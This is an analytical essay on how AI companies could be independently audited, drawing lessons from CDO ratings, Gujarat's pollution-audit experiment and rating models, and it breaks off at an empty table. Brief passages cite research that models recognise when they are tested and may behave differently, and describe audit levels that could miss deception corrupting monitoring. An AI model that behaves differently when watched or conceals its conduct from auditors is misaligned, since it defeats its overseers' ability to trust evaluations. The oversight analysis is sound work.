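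Reputation protected corporate ratings better than CDO ratings partly because thousands of companies issue bonds, so an agency that offends one of them risks little of its income. In a 2008 *Summary Report* on the agencies, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that 11 banks had arranged 92 per cent of a sample of 368 CDOs built from mortgage securities, or about 31 deals each on average. An agency that offended one of these banks risked losing far more than a single fee.

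An AI evaluator has even fewer potential clients. It also can't rely on its reputation as a corporate rater can, because reputation depends on mistakes coming to light. When a company with a AAA rating defaults, everyone knows which agency rated it. An AI evaluator could be too generous for ten years without a catastrophe to expose it, while a strict one would lose business without any evidence that its strictness was warranted. This lack of feedback is the main reason to think that issuer-pays would work worse for AI than it has for corporate bonds.

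### An experiment in paying auditors differently

The best evidence on how to fix the problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required plants with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. Each plant chose and paid its auditor and sent the report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test an alternative, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

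They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, the plants went on hiring their own auditors. In the other, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- A separate technical team went back to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the auditor's measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
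- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke). Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. The false readings clustered just below the legal limit, which suggests that many auditors wrote down whatever number would pass.

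The new rules made auditors about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was over the limit. Many audit firms audited plants in both groups, and the same firm reported more honestly when the plant was no longer its client, so the auditors already knew how to measure pollution. Plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

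The experiment doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Random assignment probably accounted for much of the effect, since an auditor who can't win or lose a client by being lenient has little reason to be. If a central fund paid the fees but companies still picked their auditors, lenient auditors would keep getting the jobs. Payment by the company would matter much less if someone else chose the auditor.

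Gujarat also had two advantages that an AI evaluator lacks. First, a second team could put a probe in the same chimney and compare its reading with the first team's. A second team evaluating an AI company could repeat a test of whether a model helps with bioweapons, or check that the company's security logs match its claims, but it couldn't measure whether the company would keep control of a model more capable than any that exists. Second, the Gujarat regulator could fine or close a plant, which gave plants a reason to care about an honest report.

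### What six companies promised the White House

The AI companies' new commitments are closer to the system that Gujarat abandoned. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have controls that monitor its models in training and use, an internal team that checks that the controls work, "an independent external auditor or evaluator" that also assesses them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

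The accord had no dates until December, but the companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, they are to form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board committee meetings by then. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, is now the sixth company on the list. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

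Each company chooses its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls it is auditing, or agree on a scope narrow enough to leave out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the criticism is fair. The four layers also don't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, but nobody has announced a way to enforce it.

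Before the accord, the White House had signalled that it would leave these choices to industry. An official told Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that the leading companies needed to agree among themselves on what they wanted. Only five of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index have signed the accord. The other four, Mistral and the three Chinese companies, each received a D- or an F.

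Anthropic appears to be the only signatory so far to have publicly named evaluators in connection with the accord. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

The two main appointees, METR and Accenture, have very different relationships with Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from frontier AI companies. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR has placed six evaluators inside Anthropic and that the company can't veto what they publish. Accenture is a commercial partner. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building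 up embedded evaluation, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

The contract's $1 billion over five years comes to $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3 per cent of Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion. On that measure, Accenture could afford to lose it. But its subsidiary Faculty is far smaller, and the people whose jobs depend on the contract will write the assessments. Accenture also has a business interest in customers trusting Claude. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own standard that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Anthropic concedes the problem with funding, saying that the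 money should come from a pooled or government source and that neither exists yet.

### Other ways to pay and appoint

Six arrangements are available for AI, and some of them already exist.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who appoints | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer or donor-funded grader | Donors | The grader itself | Companies can refuse to share information |
| Company-hired auditor | The company | The company | Lenient auditors get more work |
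| Licensed verification body | The company | The company, from an approved list | Lenient bodies get more work unless the government checks them |
| Pooled levy with random assignment | All companies, through a fund | An independent board, by lot | It needs a law or a joint agreement, and enough qualified evaluators |
| Government evaluator | Taxpayers | The government | Political pressure |
| Insurer | The company, through premiums | The company, within any legal rules | An insurer can't lose more than its capital |

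#### Donor-funded graders

The Future of Life Institute appoints itself as an evaluator, so AI companies can't stop it from publishing a bad grade or go elsewhere for a more favorable version of the same index. But it has limited access to information that companies don't publish.

Donors can have interests of their own. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave the Institute $10 million in 2015. The Institute still gave xAI a failing grade in its Summer 2026 index, so there is no sign of favouritism, but readers can't judge that without knowing about the gift. AVERI, a non-profit that former OpenAI policy chief Miles Brundage set up to promote safety audits, accepts donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, but not from executives (Fortune, 2026). Many of these employees probably want stricter oversight, but they may also own shares in the companies that the auditors would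 examine.

#### Licensed verification bodies

Several US proposals would have the government license private organisations to certify AI companies. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, describes it in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. The government would set the outcomes it wants, licensed bodies would compete to verify whether companies achieve them, and companies that take part would gain legal clarity. Supporters argue that private experts know the technology better than legislators and can update technical standards faster.

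AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes three legislative efforts to have outside verifiers assess AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. California's SB 813, which failed, would have shielded certified companies from some lawsuits. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it.

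AI Frontiers objects that the company would typically still select and pay the verifier. If a company in Connecticut could approach all five verifiers before choosing one, it would be in the same position as the company with five graders, whose C became a 2.86. The history of credit ratings also gives reason to doubt licences. The SEC has given selected agencies official status since 1975, and all three large agencies had it when they rated the CDOs. A licence would help more if it came with a duty to report every verifier a company had approached, and if the government repeated a sample of the verifiers' tests and withdrew licences from those that had missed serious faults.

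#### Pooled levies and random assignment

The Gujarat design could be adapted to AI. Every frontier company would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to its spending on model training. An independent board would keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign them to companies at random for a fixed term, and pay them a fee set in advance. A second team would repeat some of the evaluators' work.

The US came close to doing something similar for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to create a board that would assign an agency to each new structured security. The final law required a study instead, and the SEC never set up the board. Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well. Back-checks partly address this objection, because the board could stop assigning work to evaluators whose results failed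 them.

A shortage of evaluators is the harder problem for AI. Gujarat had plenty of audit firms, but few organisations can assess a frontier model, and some of those specialise in a single area such as biology. If five evaluators are qualified to judge whether a company could lose control of its models, and three have commercial or personal ties to that company, the draw is between the other two, and the company can probably guess which one will be chosen. Frequent rotation would also lose what an evaluator had learned about a company's systems. Non-renewable terms of two or three years would be a reasonable compromise.

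The six signatories could set up such a fund without waiting for a law. Even a company that hires its own auditor can copy parts of the design by fixing the fee and term in advance, giving up the right to block publication, and disclosing every other auditor it consulted. An auditor should insist on these terms before starting work, when it has the most bargaining power.

#### Government evaluators

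Public funding removes the commercial conflict of interest but can introduce a political one. The main US government evaluator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This doesn't show that anyone has changed a test result. But the White House wants American companies to stay ahead of China, and an evaluator who reports to it may hesitate to say that a leading American model is too dangerous to release. A government evaluator would be better protected if its director had a fixed term and the law required it to publish its findings on a schedule.

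#### Insurers

An insurer that covers an AI company's liability loses money if it underestimates the risk. AI Frontiers therefore proposes making this insurance compulsory, so that the company's evaluator has its own capital at stake. Insurers could require better security before offering cover, or charge badly prepared companies more.

But insurers also need a loss history to set prices. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers excluding AI from their policies, and recommends a national database of incidents to supply the missing data. It also recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear accidents.

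Insurers would undervalue the worst cases because they can't lose more than their capital. Suppose an AI company has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million a year. An insurer with $1 billion of capital has an expected loss of only $1 million a year, so it has a hundredth of the incentive to prevent the disaster. A federal backstop would make more cover available, but it wouldn't strengthen the insurer's incentive unless the government charged for the risk or set conditions.

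Companies can shop for insurers as well. If three insurers estimate the same risk and the company buys from the cheapest, it will usually pick the one that underestimated the risk most. Claims soon lead a car insurer to correct such an error, but an insurer of AI catastrophes could collect premiums for years before discovering it. Insurance is therefore a better check on frequent, moderate harms, such as data breaches or small cyberattacks, than on the catastrophes that preparedness grades cover.

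Large customers could demand audits too, as Brundage has suggested. They would probably care most about whether the product works reliably and keeps their data safe, because a bank buying an AI model suffers almost none of the harm from an epidemic.

### Shares, free access and job moves

An evaluator can depend on a company without receiving a fee from it. Owning shares is the clearest example, and Anthropic says its evaluators should own none. Former employees are the most likely to have this conflict, since they often keep shares they earned there. An evaluator should require staff to sell such shares or bar those who keep them from working on that company and its direct rivals. The rule should cover rivals because harsh grades for OpenAI could benefit a shareholder in Anthropic.

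Free access to models is harder to avoid. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that it uses free model access and computing credits from AI companies. Testing a frontier model thoroughly can be expensive, so free access can save a non-profit a lot of money. A company that dislikes a report can also delay access to its next model. An evaluator could reduce this pressure by paying the normal price when it can afford to, and by getting the company to commit in writing to providing access to several future models.

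Personal ties are common because the field is small. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of a security incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which carried out the investigation, says that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee has also left to work at METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many of them. The essay also objects that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Friendships may or may not affect an evaluator's judgement, but this power gives Anthropic leverage over even an impartial evaluator.

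*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts who later joined a company they had rated gave it inflated ratings before they left. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, so the hope of a bank job could also encourage good work. When an analyst goes to work for a company they recently rated, US law now requires the rating agency to review those ratings and revise any that the conflict of interest influenced.

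AI evaluators could adopt the same rule. A long ban on moving between companies and evaluators would do much more harm in AI, because most people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at the companies that build them. A shorter restriction would deal with the worst cases by barring new recruits from grading their former employer for a year or two and requiring staff to stop evaluating a company as soon as they begin discussing a job there.

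## Getting evidence and checking it

An independent evaluator can still reach the wrong grade if the company supplies all the evidence. The CDO raters relied on figures from the banks, seldom checked them, and gave the banks software that showed how a deal would score. Evaluators of AI companies start with less evidence, mostly documents that the companies write about themselves. They need ways to check whether those documents describe what the companies do.

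### What the CDO raters could see

Rating agencies often graded a CDO before its manager had bought all the assets. Only limits defined the rest of the pool, such as a minimum average rating and a maximum share of securities from one lender. An agency could model the worst pool those limits allowed, or a sample pool the bank proposed, but it couldn't examine loans that nobody had chosen yet.

Lenders and banks supplied the data on the underlying mortgages. SEC staff examined the three large rating agencies and found in July 2008 that none of them verified this data. The agencies saw checking the data as the banks' job but didn't ask the banks to confirm that they had done it. If a borrower had lied about income, the false figure could pass through the mortgage pool into the CDO and its rating.

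Better evidence existed, because banks hired Clayton Holdings to review samples of mortgages before buying them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 28 per cent of the loans Clayton reviewed between January 2006 and June 2007 failed to meet the relevant lending standards, and that the banks accepted 39 per cent of those anyway. Clayton's former president told the Commission that the firm had offered its findings to the rating agencies, which didn't accept them.

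Some analysts wanted more detailed data. In 2001, Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, asked for loan-by-loan data on a CDO that S&P was rating. A senior colleague called the request "totally unreasonable" and wanted an estimate regardless. *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) puts weak SEC oversight first among the reasons the agencies misjudged new mortgage products, though the law barred the SEC from overseeing the substance of the rating models (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, 2011).

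S&P also left some of its own evidence unused. Raiter told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that senior managers wouldn't pay to update the mortgage model with new loan data. S&P already rated most of the market, often 92 per cent or more, so a better model would have brought in no extra revenue.

The banks could find out how a deal would score before they submitted it. S&P let anyone download its CDO Evaluator, and Moody's and Fitch released similar programs. A bank could swap one asset for another, run the software again, and repeat until the deal only just earned the rating the bank wanted. Suppose two securities are both rated BBB, but one pays 1.5 percentage points more than a government bond and the other pays 2.5 points more because traders consider it riskier. A model that uses only the letter rating scores them the same. Filling a $500 million pool with the higher-yielding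 kind would therefore bring in an extra $5 million a year without changing the rating.

Publishing the software benefited investors, who could repeat the calculation and object to it. The harm came from letting banks adjust their deals to fit a fixed test whose inputs nobody verified.

### Scoring what AI companies publish

The cheapest evidence about an AI company is what it publishes, mainly its safety framework and the reports that accompany new models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under four headings of equal weight:

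- Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has named yet, and works out how they could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis covers how much risk the company will accept, and which measurements would show that it has reached the limit.
- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, and evidence that they work.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

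A framework scores zero on a criterion it doesn't mention, 25 per cent for limited information, 50 per cent for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75 per cent for substantial detail. The scale also includes scores of 10, 90 and 100 per cent. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative statements ("we may consider").

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
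|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
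| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Best of all twelve | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

The bottom row combines the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. That combined score is three times the median of 18 per cent, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting what rivals have already promised.

All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure it. No company had a process for discovering new kinds of danger, seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk. The scores are based on documents from 2025, and Anthropic issued a new version of its framework in February 2026.

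The scores are less exact than they look. One researcher scored the first three headings, another scored governance, and two more reviewed everything until few disagreements remained. That makes the scoring more consistent across companies, but we can't tell from it how much two people scoring separately would have differed.

An evaluator can measure agreement between scorers with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Two people score the same frameworks before they compare notes. Suppose each gives zero on 70 per cent of the criteria and a positive score on the rest. If they assigned those scores at random, they would agree on whether a criterion deserved a zero 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they actually agree 80 per cent of the time, they have covered 22 of the 42 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, so kappa is 0.52. The correction is especially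 useful when most scores are close to zero, because two careless scorers would then agree often.

Small disagreements over scores can change the ranking. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one from 25 to 50 per cent would add 0.38 points to the overall score. About three such changes would erase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

A company's ranking also depends on which evidence the rater counts. SaferAI placed Meta just above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which considered a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. Stelling and colleagues scored only written commitments, and Meta's were more explicit. They did not judge whether a promised process was good or whether the company followed it. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without a report on it.

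### Getting behind the documents

A survey can fill gaps in the published record, as the AI Safety Index survey does, but the answers are still the company's own claims. Questions with checkable answers help, so "How many people can copy the full model?" is better than "Is your security strong?", particularly if the evaluator also asks for the access list.

Interviews can show whether staff know and follow the policy. An evaluator might ask five people separately who could stop a release on a Saturday night. If they give three different names, the company has a problem that the evaluator would not have found by reading its framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends interviewing staff across safety, security, policy and product teams, because the people who write a policy may not be the ones who carry it out. The evaluator should choose whom to interview,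 and the company should promise not to punish anyone for answering.

Internal documents give firmer evidence because staff usually wrote them for purposes other than the evaluation. Useful ones include release checklists, incident reports, records of who overruled whom, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A safety test dated two days after the model's release is more informative than a promise to test before release.

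The evaluator should also pick the records. Suppose a company skipped a required check in 10 per cent of its release decisions. An evaluator who draws 20 decisions at random has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the company selects the 20 decisions, the chance may be close to zero. If the company skipped the check only 2 per cent of the time, the evaluator would need 114 randomly drawn records for a 90 per cent chance of finding a failure. Many companies won't have made that many decisions, in which case it makes sense to read them all.

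Testing the model shows what it can do, regardless of what is written about it. An outsider with ordinary customer access can send requests and read the replies, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or its safeguards blocked the answer. To find out, an evaluator needs to test a version without safeguards, which also shows how much harm could result if the safeguards failed. Testing the normal version then shows how well the safeguards withstand determined attacks.

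A good result for one model can still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways in which this happens:

- The company may run other models, including internal ones with fewer restrictions, that the evaluator never sees.
- It may change a filter or connect the model to a new tool after the test.
- A model that behaves safely in a chat may cause harm as part of a larger system that takes many actions by itself.
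- The public service may be secure while the servers that store the model are not, so a thief could take the model and run it without any safeguards.

Continuous access deals with some of these problems, because the evaluator can watch for changes between formal reviews. Governance may need a deep review only once or twice a year, but a filter that engineers can change in an afternoon needs automatic monitoring. Long contact can make an evaluator less willing to criticise the company, so continuous access increases the need for independence.

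A company can refuse any of these requests. Financial auditors qualify their opinion when a client withholds evidence they need, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors likewise draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason. Because a refusal is evidence about the company, the evaluator should record exactly what it asked for, so that readers can distinguish what the company refused to provide from what the evaluator never requested.

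### What an audit can conclude

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much the auditor has verified rather than taken on trust. The level describes confidence in the auditor's conclusion, so an audit at a high level could still find that a company's safety practice is poor.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor could conclude | What it could still miss |
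|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; customer-style access to several versions of one system, and some internal information | A three-week test found no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out, gaps between paper and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more; deeper access to key systems, internal records and staff | The auditor repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that this release followed the rules | Problems in areas it didn't sample, secret training of models, sophisticated fraud |
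| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, records and decisions | No undisclosed training above an agreed size has taken place | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or tampered hardware |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits even if it was trying to cheat | Wholly new methods of evasion |

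At level 1, the auditor depends heavily on statements from company staff. At level 2, it relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself but still assumes the company isn't actively deceiving it. At level 3, it would catch most concealment. Level 4 draws on the verification of arms control treaties, and Brundage and colleagues envision it for uses such as checking an agreement between the United States and China.

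Reviews had only just reached level 1 by December 2025. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its models among the first to reach it. Most other evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's scores would fall below level 1, since they draw mainly or entirely on public documents.

Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 audits to become practical by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be feasible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic could support a level 2 audit, but the evaluators would also have to repeat the company's tests, confirm that the tested model is the one customers use, and trace real decisions through the records.

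Grading a whole company's preparedness requires at least a level 2 audit, because a level 1 audit reveals little beyond the system it examines. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, though they call these loose estimates. Auditing all nine companies in the AI Safety Index at level 2 would therefore cost at least $9 million. Anthropic alone plans to invest more than twenty times that, $200 million a year, in its partnership with Accenture. The shortage of qualified people and the companies' reluctance to share secrets are probably bigger obstacles than money. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that could carry out such audits and would gain from demand for them, but the proposal also lists what each level would miss, so it isn't purely promotional.

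### Designing to the test

Once companies know the criteria, they can write policy to fit them. A company with a median score could raise it from 18 to 54 per cent on SaferAI's rubric by copying the strongest passages from its rivals' frameworks, without changing its practices. SaferAI helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, which then came third. A framework written with SaferAI's help is likely to fit the rubric, though this need not mean favouritism, since SaferAI publishes its reasons for every score.

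A company can also move its own thresholds. xAI's draft framework set limits on a model's hacking ability. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 with abilities beyond those limits, and the final framework, published in August, omitted the limits. Stelling and colleagues don't establish why. The law may also encourage vague commitments, such as a promise to act "as appropriate", which are hard to break, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

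The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models often recognise that they are being tested. Good behaviour in a test may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

Companies gain less from copying an evaluator's criteria when some are hidden. An evaluator could write 65 criteria, choose 20 at random to withhold, and publish the other 45 before scoring. The random draw makes the two sets about equally hard, so if a company scores 60 per cent on the published criteria and 30 per cent on the hidden ones, the lower score is probably the better guide to its practice. The evaluator should reveal the hidden criteria afterwards, so that the company can dispute its scores, and write new ones for the next round. The company still needs to know the general standard in advance, because it would be unfair to mark it down for failing to guess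 what the evaluator wants.

Tests of models need similar protection. Brundage and colleagues propose running them where the company can't watch and getting it to promise not to keep the questions or train on them. An evaluator can also plant a distinctive made-up phrase among the questions. If a later model can complete the phrase, the company has probably trained it on the test.

Unannounced checks make it harder for a company to tidy up before a visit. Brundage and colleagues include regular surprise inspections only at level 4, but a simple version needs no new technology and could start much sooner. The contract could let the evaluator choose one day each quarter to ask for that morning's access list or the record of the latest release decision, without telling the company in advance which day or which records.

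Drills test whether a plan works, which can't be established by reading it. Suppose a company promises in its framework that it can cut off a stolen account's access to a model within an hour. The evaluator sets up a harmless test account, reports it as stolen, and times the response. If three drills take 40 minutes, 70 minutes and six hours, the company has missed its own target twice, and the six-hour delay may have occurred because only one person knew the procedure. Staff who expect a drill will respond faster than they would in a real emergency, so the evaluator should warn only the few managers needed to keep the drill safe, and should run at least one drill outside working hours.

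## How raters modelled CDO losses they had never observed

Even with accurate data on every mortgage, a rating agency would have had to estimate how likely a CDO's assets were to default together. The agencies had never seen CDOs of this kind go through a housing crash, so they used models. Moody's introduced the best-known early method, the binomial expansion, in 1996. By mid-2005 all three large agencies were using another, the Gaussian copula. Both methods were mathematically sound, but they depended on a default correlation that nobody could measure.

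### Replacing linked bonds with independent ones

Suppose a CDO holds 60 bonds of $10 million each, issued by six companies in each of ten industries, and each bond has a 2.81 per cent chance of default. If the bonds defaulted independently, the binomial formula would give the chance of any number of defaults. But companies in the same industry tend to fail together. The binomial expansion method therefore replaces the pool with a smaller number of larger bonds that are assumed to default independently. The number of these larger bonds is called the diversity score.

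Moody's originally took the diversity score from a table. One company in an industry counted as 1, two as 1.5, three as 2 and six as 3, because each extra company in the same industry adds less diversification than the first. In Fender and Kiff's example, ten industries with six companies each give a score of 30. The model pool therefore holds 30 independent bonds of $20 million, each with a 2.81 per cent chance of default.

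If D is the diversity score and p is the chance that each bond defaults, the chance of exactly j defaults is:

P(j) = D! / (j! × (D − j)!) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᴰ⁻ʲ

Investors recover 45 per cent of a defaulted bond, so each default in the model pool costs $11 million. The lower tranches absorb the first $25 million of losses. Two defaults cost $22 million, so the senior tranche loses nothing. A third raises total losses to $33 million, and the senior tranche loses $8 million.

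| Defaults among the 30 bonds | Chance | Loss to the senior tranche | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 94.87% | None | $0 |
| 3 | 4.17% | $8 million | $334,000 |
| 4 | 0.81% | $19 million | $155,000 |
| 5 | 0.12% | $30 million | $37,000 |
| 6 or more | 0.02% | $41 million or more | $7,000 |

The last column adds up to $533,000, or 0.093 per cent of the $575 million senior tranche, which is the expected loss that Fender and Kiff report. (A footnote in their paper gives the recovery rate as 30 per cent, but 45 per cent reproduces their figures.)

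An analyst could do the binomial calculation on a spreadsheet and a colleague could check it, but it understates extreme losses. When Fender and Kiff simulated the 60 linked bonds directly, the senior tranche's expected loss was 0.118 per cent, compared with 0.093 per cent under the binomial method. The gap widened with more subordination and with links between industries as well as within them. In one such case, with $50 million of subordination, the simulated loss was four times the binomial one. The method was therefore least accurate for the safest tranches, which were the ones AAA investors bought.

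Moody's knew this and compensated by putting a higher default probability into the formula. When assessing a tranche for its top rating, it multiplied the probability by 1.5, which would raise 2.81 per cent to 4.22 per cent. In this example the change nearly triples the expected loss, to 0.27 per cent, which is higher than the simulation's result.

#### From a table to a formula

In 2000 Moody's adopted a new way to calculate the diversity score for CDOs that held tranches of other deals. Gluck and Remeza (2000), in *Moody's Approach to Rating Multisector CDOs*, derive it from the default correlation, written ρ. For n bonds of equal size and quality, with the same correlation between every pair, the score is:

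D = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The formula sets D so that the share of bonds that default has the same variance in the model pool as in the real one. That variance is p(1 − p)/D for the model pool's D independent bonds, and p(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n for the real pool's n correlated bonds. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for D gives the formula.

Adding more bonds of the same kind soon barely raises the diversity score. At a correlation of 14 per cent, 100 bonds have a score of 6.7 and 200 bonds a score of 6.9. The score can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or about 7, however many bonds the CDO holds.

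The choice of diversity score has a large effect on the rating. Gary Witt, a former managing director in Moody's CDO group, illustrated this for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in *Statement of Gary Witt* (2010). In his example, $100 million of BBB bonds, each with a 5 per cent chance of defaulting and paying nothing, back a $70 million senior tranche. With a diversity score of 10, the tranche has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of default, enough for a rating two steps below the top. Raising the score to 20 cuts the chance to 1 in 30,000, which is clearly Aaa.

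The binomial method worked best for pools of loans to companies in many different industries. Moody's used a diversity score to rate such pools, according to Creditflux's investor guide *Debt tranches and ratings*.

### The Gaussian copula

The Gaussian copula keeps all the real bonds and links them through a shared influence. In its simplest form, the model gives each borrower i a hidden credit factor, Xᵢ, made of two parts:

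Xᵢ = √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × Zᵢ

M represents the state of the economy and is the same for every borrower, while Zᵢ represents the borrower's own luck. The computer draws both at random from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, or bell curve. The asset correlation, ρ, sets how much the economy matters compared with luck. The square roots keep X on the same bell curve whatever the value of ρ, so an analyst can change how closely the borrowers are linked without changing any borrower's own chance of default.

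A borrower defaults if X falls below a threshold, which the analyst sets to match the borrower's default probability. For the bonds in the earlier example, the threshold is −1.91, because a draw from a standard bell curve falls below −1.91 about 2.81 per cent of the time.

With an asset correlation of 20 per cent, the state of the economy changes the risk a great deal:

| State of the economy (M) | Chance of a state this bad or worse | Chance that each bond defaults | Expected defaults among 60 bonds |
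|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 50% | 1.6% | 1 |
| −1 | 16% | 5.1% | 3 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 12.8% | 8 |
| −3 | 0.1% | 26% | 16 |

If the asset correlation were zero, each bond would have a 2.81 per cent chance of default in every state, and 16 defaults would be almost impossible.

To rate a CDO, the computer draws a single value of M and a separate value of Z for each borrower, counts the defaults and works out which tranches bear the loss. It repeats this many times and averages the results. The agencies' versions were more elaborate, with stronger links between borrowers in the same industry. According to Fender and Kiff, for some CDOs with complicated payment rules, the computer needed hours to find how much subordination a AAA tranche required, and the bank might change the deal in the meantime.

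#### One assumption, several grades

Default correlation is lower than asset correlation because defaults are rare. For bonds with a 2.81 per cent chance of default, an asset correlation of 30 per cent means a default correlation of 7.56 per cent. If one of the bonds defaults, the chance that another in its industry also defaults rises from 2.81 to about 10 per cent.

Fender and Kiff ran the 60-bond pool through a simulation using approximations of each agency's correlation assumptions:

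| Asset correlation within industries | Asset correlation between industries | Whose assumption it resembles | Senior expected loss, $25 million subordination | Senior expected loss, $50 million subordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
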